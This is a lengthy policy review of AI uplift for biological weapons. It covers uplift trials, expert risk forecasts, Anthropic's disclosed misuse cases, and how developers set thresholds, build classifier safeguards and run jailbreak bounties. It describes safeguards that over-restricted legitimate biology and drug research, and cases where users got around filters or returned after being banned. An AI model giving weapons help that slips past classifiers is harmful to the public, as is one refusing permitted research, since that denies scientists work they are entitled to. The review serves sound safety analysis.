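Teran's evidence extends only to April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had just released models that did noticeably better on biological tests. In one set of biological data analysis problems, Anthropic's model solved 30% of those that a panel of experts could not. The two companies judged that their models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not replace an expert in developing a new catastrophic weapon. This is consistent with the other evidence that AI has lowered the expertise barrier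 faster than the biological barriers.

### The same tools in medicine

The medical benefits of these tools are further along than the worst dangers. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine researchers had to guess the shape of the virus's surface protein from what they knew about related viruses. Scientists published the actual structure six weeks after the genetic sequence became available. The National Academies committee estimated that AI tools could now predict the structure of a similar protein within hours.

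Researchers were also lucky that they already knew how to hold this protein in a stable shape, which the leading vaccines needed to work well, from years of laboratory work on a related virus. AI can now help them explore many more ways of stabilising a protein, which would be valuable in an outbreak of a less familiar disease. SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine from the University of Washington's protein institute, was the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a late-stage clinical trial.

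Antibody treatments could benefit similarly. During the pandemic, researchers looked for useful antibodies in the blood cells of people who had been infected. The committee expected better design tools to let them start from a virus's sequence instead, without waiting for patients to recover. Designed proteins could be used in diagnostic tests as well as treatments.

Other AI systems help detect outbreaks. HealthMap, which searches news and other public sources for signs of disease, identified early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Newer models can quickly identify known pathogens from genetic data, and the committee thought monitoring such data in nearly real time was feasible.

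In drug discovery, AI can suggest what to investigate as well as which molecules to make. The Frontier Model Forum cites a 2025 model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave and pointed to a possible treatment. Even the work on viruses that infect bacteria has a medical purpose, since doctors might one day use them to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

The committee noted that an antibody is a single protein and is far easier to make than a working virus. A hospital laboratory and an attacker could both use AI to produce a design, but an attacker who wanted to cause a pandemic would have much more work left to do. This advantage for defenders does not extend to toxins, which are often proteins too. AI also cannot remove the need to test a medicine in people and manufacture it, which can take much longer than designing it.

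*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, based at the Atlantic Council, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for defending the country against biological threats. It called for investment in disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical treatments, as well as safeguards.

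The National Academies committee made similar recommendations. It urged agencies to keep funding research on infectious disease and to set up a partnership with industry to provide AI tools and computing power quickly in an emergency. It also wanted the government to build better public datasets for biology. These would help with medicines, but they would also reduce the shortage of data that the committee had identified as a barrier to misuse. The committee accepted that agencies might need to weigh the risks and benefits of particular research.

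Restrictions can also do harm. The committee heard that experts could not at first use AlphaFold 3 to develop an mpox vaccine, because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses. The experts got access after several weeks. In a new outbreak, a delay that long could cancel most of the time the tool would have saved.

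## Trials of whether AI helps people do biological work

Restricting AI tools makes people safer only if the tools would let someone do harm they could not otherwise do. Researchers test this by giving one group AI and the internet, giving another group the internet alone, and comparing the results. In the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners without it. But on written and computer-based problems, AI has sometimes helped beginners a great deal.

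### How researchers measure uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as an effect of access to AI, so measuring it requires a comparison group. If 30% of people with a chatbot finish a task, researchers can't tell whether the chatbot helped without knowing how many finish with a search engine instead.

Random assignment stops the more able or enthusiastic people from ending up mostly in one group. The judges should also score the work without knowing who had AI. Participants always know whether they have AI, so those who do may feel more confident or try harder.

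Some studies score answers to questions, others score written plans, and only a few check whether people can do the work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different settings. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure, because AI might help with one of these and not another.

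### Early planning exercises and a virology test

The first studies had no comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might carry out a biological attack. The students got relevant information, but they might have found it with a search engine.

RAND added a comparison group in an exercise published in January 2024. The 45 participants varied in their knowledge of biology and of language models. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use the internet and a language model, and others to use only the internet. Experts then scored the teams' attack plans, and the teams with a model did not score significantly higher.

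*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 RAND teams and a p-value of 0.64. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A study with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

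By 2025, models had become good enough at biology to make the question more urgent. That year Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must identify all the correct ones, so guessing seldom works.

On this troubleshooting test, o3 outperformed 94% of experts, even on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists scored 22% on average, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no help from AI or colleagues.

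Experts wrote the questions in technical language, but a beginner might not know what to ask or notice when an answer was wrong. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that it was unclear how well such scores predicted how much AI would help beginners.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran its trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported the results on February 18, five days after the intelligence warning's reported release.

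The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They all received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them the science. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

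The participants attempted five tasks that modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks of the trial. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, so the classifiers can't explain the poor results.

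Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people managed to grow human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

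Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend. That seems fair, but the trend is weaker evidence than the main result. With so many comparisons, a few will favour AI by chance. Leaving out people with poor attendance also weakens random assignment's protection against bias, because AI may have affected who kept coming.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do laboratory work may teach physical technique better than reading instructions. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

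### What the main result rules out

The results of 5.2% and 6.6% do not establish that AI was useless or harmful, as the trial's own figures show.

The AI group's success rate (5.2%) was about four-fifths of the internet group's (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79. Only nine people succeeded in total, so chance had a large influence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

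The 95% confidence interval shows how much room there is for chance. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that range is roughly 1.6% to 17%. (This simple calculation treats the 6.6% as exact, although it is uncertain too.)

The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The p-value is calculated by assuming that AI makes no difference, so it is not the probability that this assumption is true.

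Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. The trial provides strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not get 40% of such novices through the core tasks in eight weeks. But under the planned rates, AI would slightly more than double a person's chance of success, and the trial did not rule out a doubling, which is still inside the confidence interval.

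The reason is low statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect the effect about 73% of the time. The researchers had aimed for 90% power.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value probably lies in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. They put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. A modest benefit is still the best guess, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it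 deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

A modest benefit can matter more for security than for teaching. If a tool raised the pass rate from 6% to 12%, a teacher would be disappointed, but a security official might be alarmed because twice as many people could do the work.

### Computer-based tests and written plans

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which required programming, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it.

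The study's claim that AI users were 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare successes with failures, so the ratio exaggerates the difference if read as a comparison of ordinary percentages. An increase in accuracy from 5% to 17% makes a person about 3.4 times as likely to be right. This is still a large improvement, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

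On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On one long virology problem, people with AI did slightly worse than those without it, perhaps because everyone had received a scientific paper containing much of what they needed.

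The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most amateurs lack. But these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain such a large and consistent difference.

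Almost 90% of the AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This is worrying, though some may have received refusals they didn't mention.

This study and the laboratory trial both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why this study found so much more uplift. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation. A novice can copy a chatbot's correct answer into a form, but has to carry out a correct laboratory instruction by hand, often many times over several days.

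Trials of written plans have produced weaker results. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model for Amazon with people who had taken some college biology but had not finished a biology degree. Of the 139 people in the biology part, 45 planned without AI and revised their plans with it the next day, 45 did not use it, and 49 used it from the start. This let the researchers separate AI's help with writing a new plan from its help with improving an existing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI, and nobody carried them out.

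The researchers found no "material" uplift in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four types of weapon they studied. They counted uplift as material only if AI produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range on both new and revised plans. Experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as containing expert-level instruction, so the model was capable of useful explanations.

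*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by another AI developer, Reflection, describes a much smaller planning trial. Ten novices used Reflection's Beam model and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The trial compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either would add to an internet search. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant.

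The UK AI Security Institute reported more worrying findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. The institute found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

The institute also tested how well AI helps people without that expertise. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as they were with the internet alone. The institute tested this in a real laboratory. A fivefold increase could be from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would have very different consequences. The finding is hard to weigh against the other studies without the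 underlying rates and the number of participants.

The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Some of Active Site's participants succeeded without AI, so this finding alone does not demonstrate uplift. The institute's protocol result, however, fits the other evidence, which suggests that AI is better at telling novices what to do than at helping them do it.

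### What newer models may change

Some of the failures in the laboratory trial had nothing to do with manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, concentrated on one core task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer.

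Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original researchers counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and four others used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had any chance of success, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

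This makes the laboratory work look less difficult than the original results did. It doesn't show that better advice would have raised everyone's success rate to 41%, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The figure also covers only the AI group, so it doesn't by itself measure uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The older models did worse on badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. A new trial might therefore find more uplift even if its participants were no better at laboratory work.

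Other tests support the same conclusion. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, to vetted users. Teran reported that it beat the company's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in one biology test. Its largest gains were in choosing materials for the kind of task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined.

Many older tests are now too easy to be useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) found that many biology questions no longer reveal differences between models. Models have recently improved mainly on difficult questions that may be more relevant to real risks.

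Developers have responded with harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can do alone, using harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out spills, contamination and broken equipment, so it can't replace a trial with people.

Active Site's trial tested models that are now about a year and a half old. Reflection is at an early stage of laboratory trials of more capable models. Teran considers uplift trials much more informative than written tests, but the trials take months to run, and developers may release several new models in that time.

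### Tacit knowledge, teams and organisation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes, doubts that better information would make such weapons easy to build. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that expertise and organisation are the main difficulties. An interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, covers failures in state programmes that had money, buildings and trained scientists. A lone amateur with a chatbot should have more difficulty than those programmes did.

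Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* emphasises muscle memory and the use of the senses, which people develop by working beside someone experienced. A written protocol can list every step and still leave out how something should look or feel when it is going well.

Organisation is a separate problem. A weapon requires several stages of work, and the people responsible for each have to understand what the others need. They also have to stay together long enough to learn from their failures. This is harder for a secret group, whose members can't freely ask outsiders for help.

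*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article from a Georgetown University journal, applies this argument to AI. "De-skilling" is the idea that technology reduces the skill a job requires. The article argues that many assessments give too much weight to knowledge people can write down and too little to tacit knowledge, combining the stages of a project and keeping an organisation going. It recommends that governments focus on stopping dangerous groups from acquiring expertise and from combining the stages.

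Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), researchers at SecureBio, accept part of this argument but think people apply it too broadly. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they distinguish routine laboratory skills from expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. High-school students and amateurs regularly learn the basics. Jia and colleagues worry that some dangerous work might require only these basic skills, in which case a lack of laboratory experience would provide little protection.

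The laboratory trial contains evidence for both views. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. This supports Jia and colleagues' view. But fewer than 7% of either group completed all three core tasks, so learning one skill does not mean that someone can complete a whole project.

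The trial also made the work easier than it would be in real life. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. They worked alone, so the trial couldn't test teamwork. Even if a repeat of the trial found that AI helped participants a great deal, most of what Ouagrham-Gormley considers difficult would remain untested.

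In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that relying on the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard could create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills that others would expect him to lack. It is weaker evidence about biology, because living material can change or die in ways that chemicals do not.

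One way AI might reduce the need for tacit knowledge is by coaching people. A model can look at a photograph of an experiment and suggest what went wrong, somewhat as a supervisor would. In Active Site's trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The models may have been poor coaches, or the participants may not have known what to photograph. Better models would help with the first problem and perhaps the second.

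The other way is automation, which could let someone order an experiment without doing it by hand. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) argues that such laboratories can reduce the practical expertise their users need.

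AutoDNA still depended on skilled people to build the laboratory, prepare and replace its supplies, fix some equipment failures and interpret some results. The demonstrations involved DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the study didn't establish that novices could do dangerous work. For now, automation seems to shift the need for expertise from the user to the people who run the laboratory.

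AI coaching and automation do little to keep a group together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests the benefit of AI will depend on what a group already has. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack skills and equipment. An organised group can combine that information with its members' skills. A state may gain less relative to what it can already do, but even a small improvement could be important in a well-equipped programme. The largest trials tested beginners and near-beginners working alone, so they provide little evidence about groups or governments.

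### Experts' estimates of the risk

Trials measure how well people perform tasks, but governments want to know how likely a catastrophe is. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

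The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

The survey is better evidence that experts underestimated the speed of AI progress than that the true risk had risen fivefold, to 1.5%. The experts were answering a hypothetical question, and many may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be very useful to a novice in a laboratory. Active Site's trial gave novices that same model, and it did not help them finish.

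The experts expected precautions to reduce the risk substantially. They estimated the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models were also better protected against being tricked into giving dangerous help and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

A second survey tested forecasters against real results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks in Active Site's trial:

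| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups of forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

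The institute resurveyed 65 of the forecasters after they learned the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey question covered accidents as well as attacks, so a trial of what novices can do with AI would affect only part of the estimate.

The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the original group of 77, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The estimates are a useful summary of informed opinion, but they are not measurements.

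Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. But the forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. These predictions could be too low, because earlier forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests.

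GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgment to estimate the risk from lone attackers. It considers a scenario in which AI helps people plan attacks and increases the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

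Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind, so even a small increase in probability adds many expected deaths. But the estimate depends on AI giving many more graduates a practical ability, and no public trial has yet shown that it can.

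## Misuse reported by AI companies and their safeguards

AI companies can examine their users' conversations, which gives them some evidence about who is using AI for dangerous research on their own initiative. Trials can't provide this evidence, because they measure how well people do assigned biological work with AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company did not accuse any of the scientists of intending harm.

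### The five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on September 10 and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and other misuse outside biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

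The people involved were working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. At least four of the cases had links to state funding or state institutions. Anthropic withheld the names of the laboratories and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, the measures that stop its models from giving dangerous help. In one case it also shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. Bans may not last, though, since the people behind the accounts in that case were using Claude again within days.

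Anthropic wrote of the biologists that it does "not assert that they intended harm", a caveat that the Congressional Research Service repeated in its November briefing for Congress. Some news coverage was less careful. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described "potential plots" by scientists, although it also said that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. An Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO referred to "bad actors". That term fits the hackers and fraudsters Anthropic caught, but the company had not shown that it fits the biologists.

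According to Anthropic, the help the scientists got ranged from organising documents to real research assistance that sped up the work. None of the five used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. In one case, the safeguards on stronger models limited a researcher to the weakest ones, which Anthropic judged had given mainly clerical help. The company concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude, but thought they did show that state actors of concern were doing significant dual-use research and wanted American AI models for it.

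None of the five cases involved an amateur or a terrorist. They look more like the government programmes described in the March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment than the terrorists the head of MI5 worried about in October. But Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, so these cases can't show which group is the more common problem.

In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not publish how many. Because the search started from state institutions, it would miss an amateur working alone.

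### Why such cases are hard to judge

Legitimate research can require the same dangerous materials as a weapon. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives another example, captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone reading only the request for help often could not tell what the work was for.

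People with harmful aims also have good reason not to reveal them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody the way a comic-book villain might. Anthropic takes an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign that the person isn't very sophisticated.

Scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a company asked such a researcher what the work was for, it could be misled even by an honest answer.

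Investigators therefore have to rely on context, such as who funds the research, which institution will carry it out and whether the user is hiding anything. Concealment is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic doesn't serve the regions in question, and a scientist there with a harmless project would also have to hide their location to use Claude. The link to a military institute in one case is more worrying, though armies also do research to protect their soldiers from disease.

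Outsiders can't check any of these judgments, because only the company has the conversations. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is fair as far as the public is concerned, but publishing the conversations isn't realistic because it could expose the scientists and spread dangerous information. The authorities who received some of the findings may be able to test them, and an independent reviewer with access to the records could do more.

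Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the cases. It concluded that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users, and it sells that kind of access. But it also admitted that its filters had let most of the work in three of the five cases go ahead, which a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out.

In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) thinks readers tend to draw one of two wrong lessons from such disclosures, either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked and there is nothing to worry about. He would rather know what the AI could and could not help each person do. Anthropic answered that only in outline, using its own estimates and no comparison group.

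### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

The leading developers test models before releasing them and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's safety documents, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic considered the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

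Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not show that the model was safe enough without them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky. He said it preferred to be cautious because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

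This reasoning holds despite the disappointing results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices could use the same model. The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit, so a developer that requires good evidence of safety would not have relaxed its safeguards in response.

By 2026, Anthropic was also worried about people with more training. In August, it wrote that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available anywhere else. In September, it expressed only uncertainty, writing that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. The difference between the two statements matters to anyone deciding how strict the rules should be.

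In August, Anthropic also cited the Annual Threat Assessment as evidence that dangerous actors exist, and added that advanced AI could speed up state weapons programmes. The intelligence agencies had not made that link, so the assessment does not corroborate Anthropic's claim.

Anthropic's November 2026 decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of a company applying a threshold. Anthropic asked teams of experts to use the model on demanding scientific projects and had graders score their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days in the same kind of estimate for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the two projects, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.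 The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

The model therefore saved experts a lot of time in producing plans that the graders doubted would work. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews such documents, agreed with the decision but not with how the company reached it. Each new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and the company decides whether the increase is enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz called these assessments "a function of vibes" and wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Experts interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative had raised a similar objection to biological testing in general. If no score is fixed in advance, a series of small increases could carry models past the threshold without any single release seeming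 to cross it.

OpenAI has a comparable threshold, the "high" capability level, which its researchers thought its models were approaching in 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a framework for assessing and reducing risks including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which describes a shared commitment by leading developers to research, test and share safeguards against biological misuse. Each company still decides how dangerous its own model is under this commitment.

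### What the safeguards do

Anthropic's main safeguard is its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, but a less expert one. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples based on written rules about what to allow and restrict.

Broader rules catch more of the dangerous requests, but they also catch more questions from students and doctors. Anthropic deliberately includes a safety margin, so the classifier restricts some questions that are very probably harmless.

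A risk report from Anthropic lists further measures for models that need stronger protection. Staff monitor conversations after they take place, investigate suspicious users and respond quickly to newly discovered weaknesses. The company pays outsiders who find ways past the safeguards and limits who can get an exemption from the classifiers. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because someone who stole them could run the model without the other protections.

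OpenAI uses several of the same methods. Its security measures include access controls, monitoring and a programme to detect threats from its own staff, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company also has people test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. This testing is harder in biology than in most subjects because experts at breaking AI systems often can't tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of breaking AI systems. For the most sophisticated tests, OpenAI puts both on one team. Its latest public competition offers up to $50,000 for a method that reliably defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards, the Congressional Research Service reports.

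Anthropic built its biological classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In the September cases, Anthropic found that the classifier robustly blocked the kind of content it was meant to restrict. In the three cases where it let most of the work through, the research fell outside those limits and could have led to useful medicines as well as harm. The company concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits and prevent the harm when it can't identify the user's purpose, which means a better filter alone won't solve the problem.

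### The cost to scientists

Strict filters can block legitimate questions about biology. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sent certain biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model when Anthropic released it in June 2026. In practice, it restricted almost all biology requests. At release, Anthropic promised to reduce the number of harmless requests being blocked as quickly as it could.

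On August 7, Anthropic loosened Fable's biology safeguards with a retrained classifier that, in the company's own tests, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Users could now get Fable's help in understanding symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. Professional biologists gained much less because the system still restricted virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that these restrictions left Fable unusable for biology research and drug development. The headline of *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the choice as "access versus catastrophe".

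The 85% figure shows that the system interrupts users less often, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but did not give a failure rate. A company might reasonably keep that rate secret from people looking for weaknesses, but outside testers could examine it in confidence.

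Anthropic defends the original restrictions by saying the alternative was to delay the model. It estimated that perfecting the safeguards first would have kept Fable from everyone, including people with no interest in biology, for weeks or months. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction. It is a weaker argument for restrictions that still prevent some cancer researchers from using the model for their work, because their discoveries are one of the main reasons for building it.

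### Vetted access

Developers have responded to those researchers by checking who they are and then relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI did this with its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic applies the same idea to a general model by releasing it in two versions.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes the same arrangement for version 5.1. In June, the company had given the first version of Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence and infrastructure.

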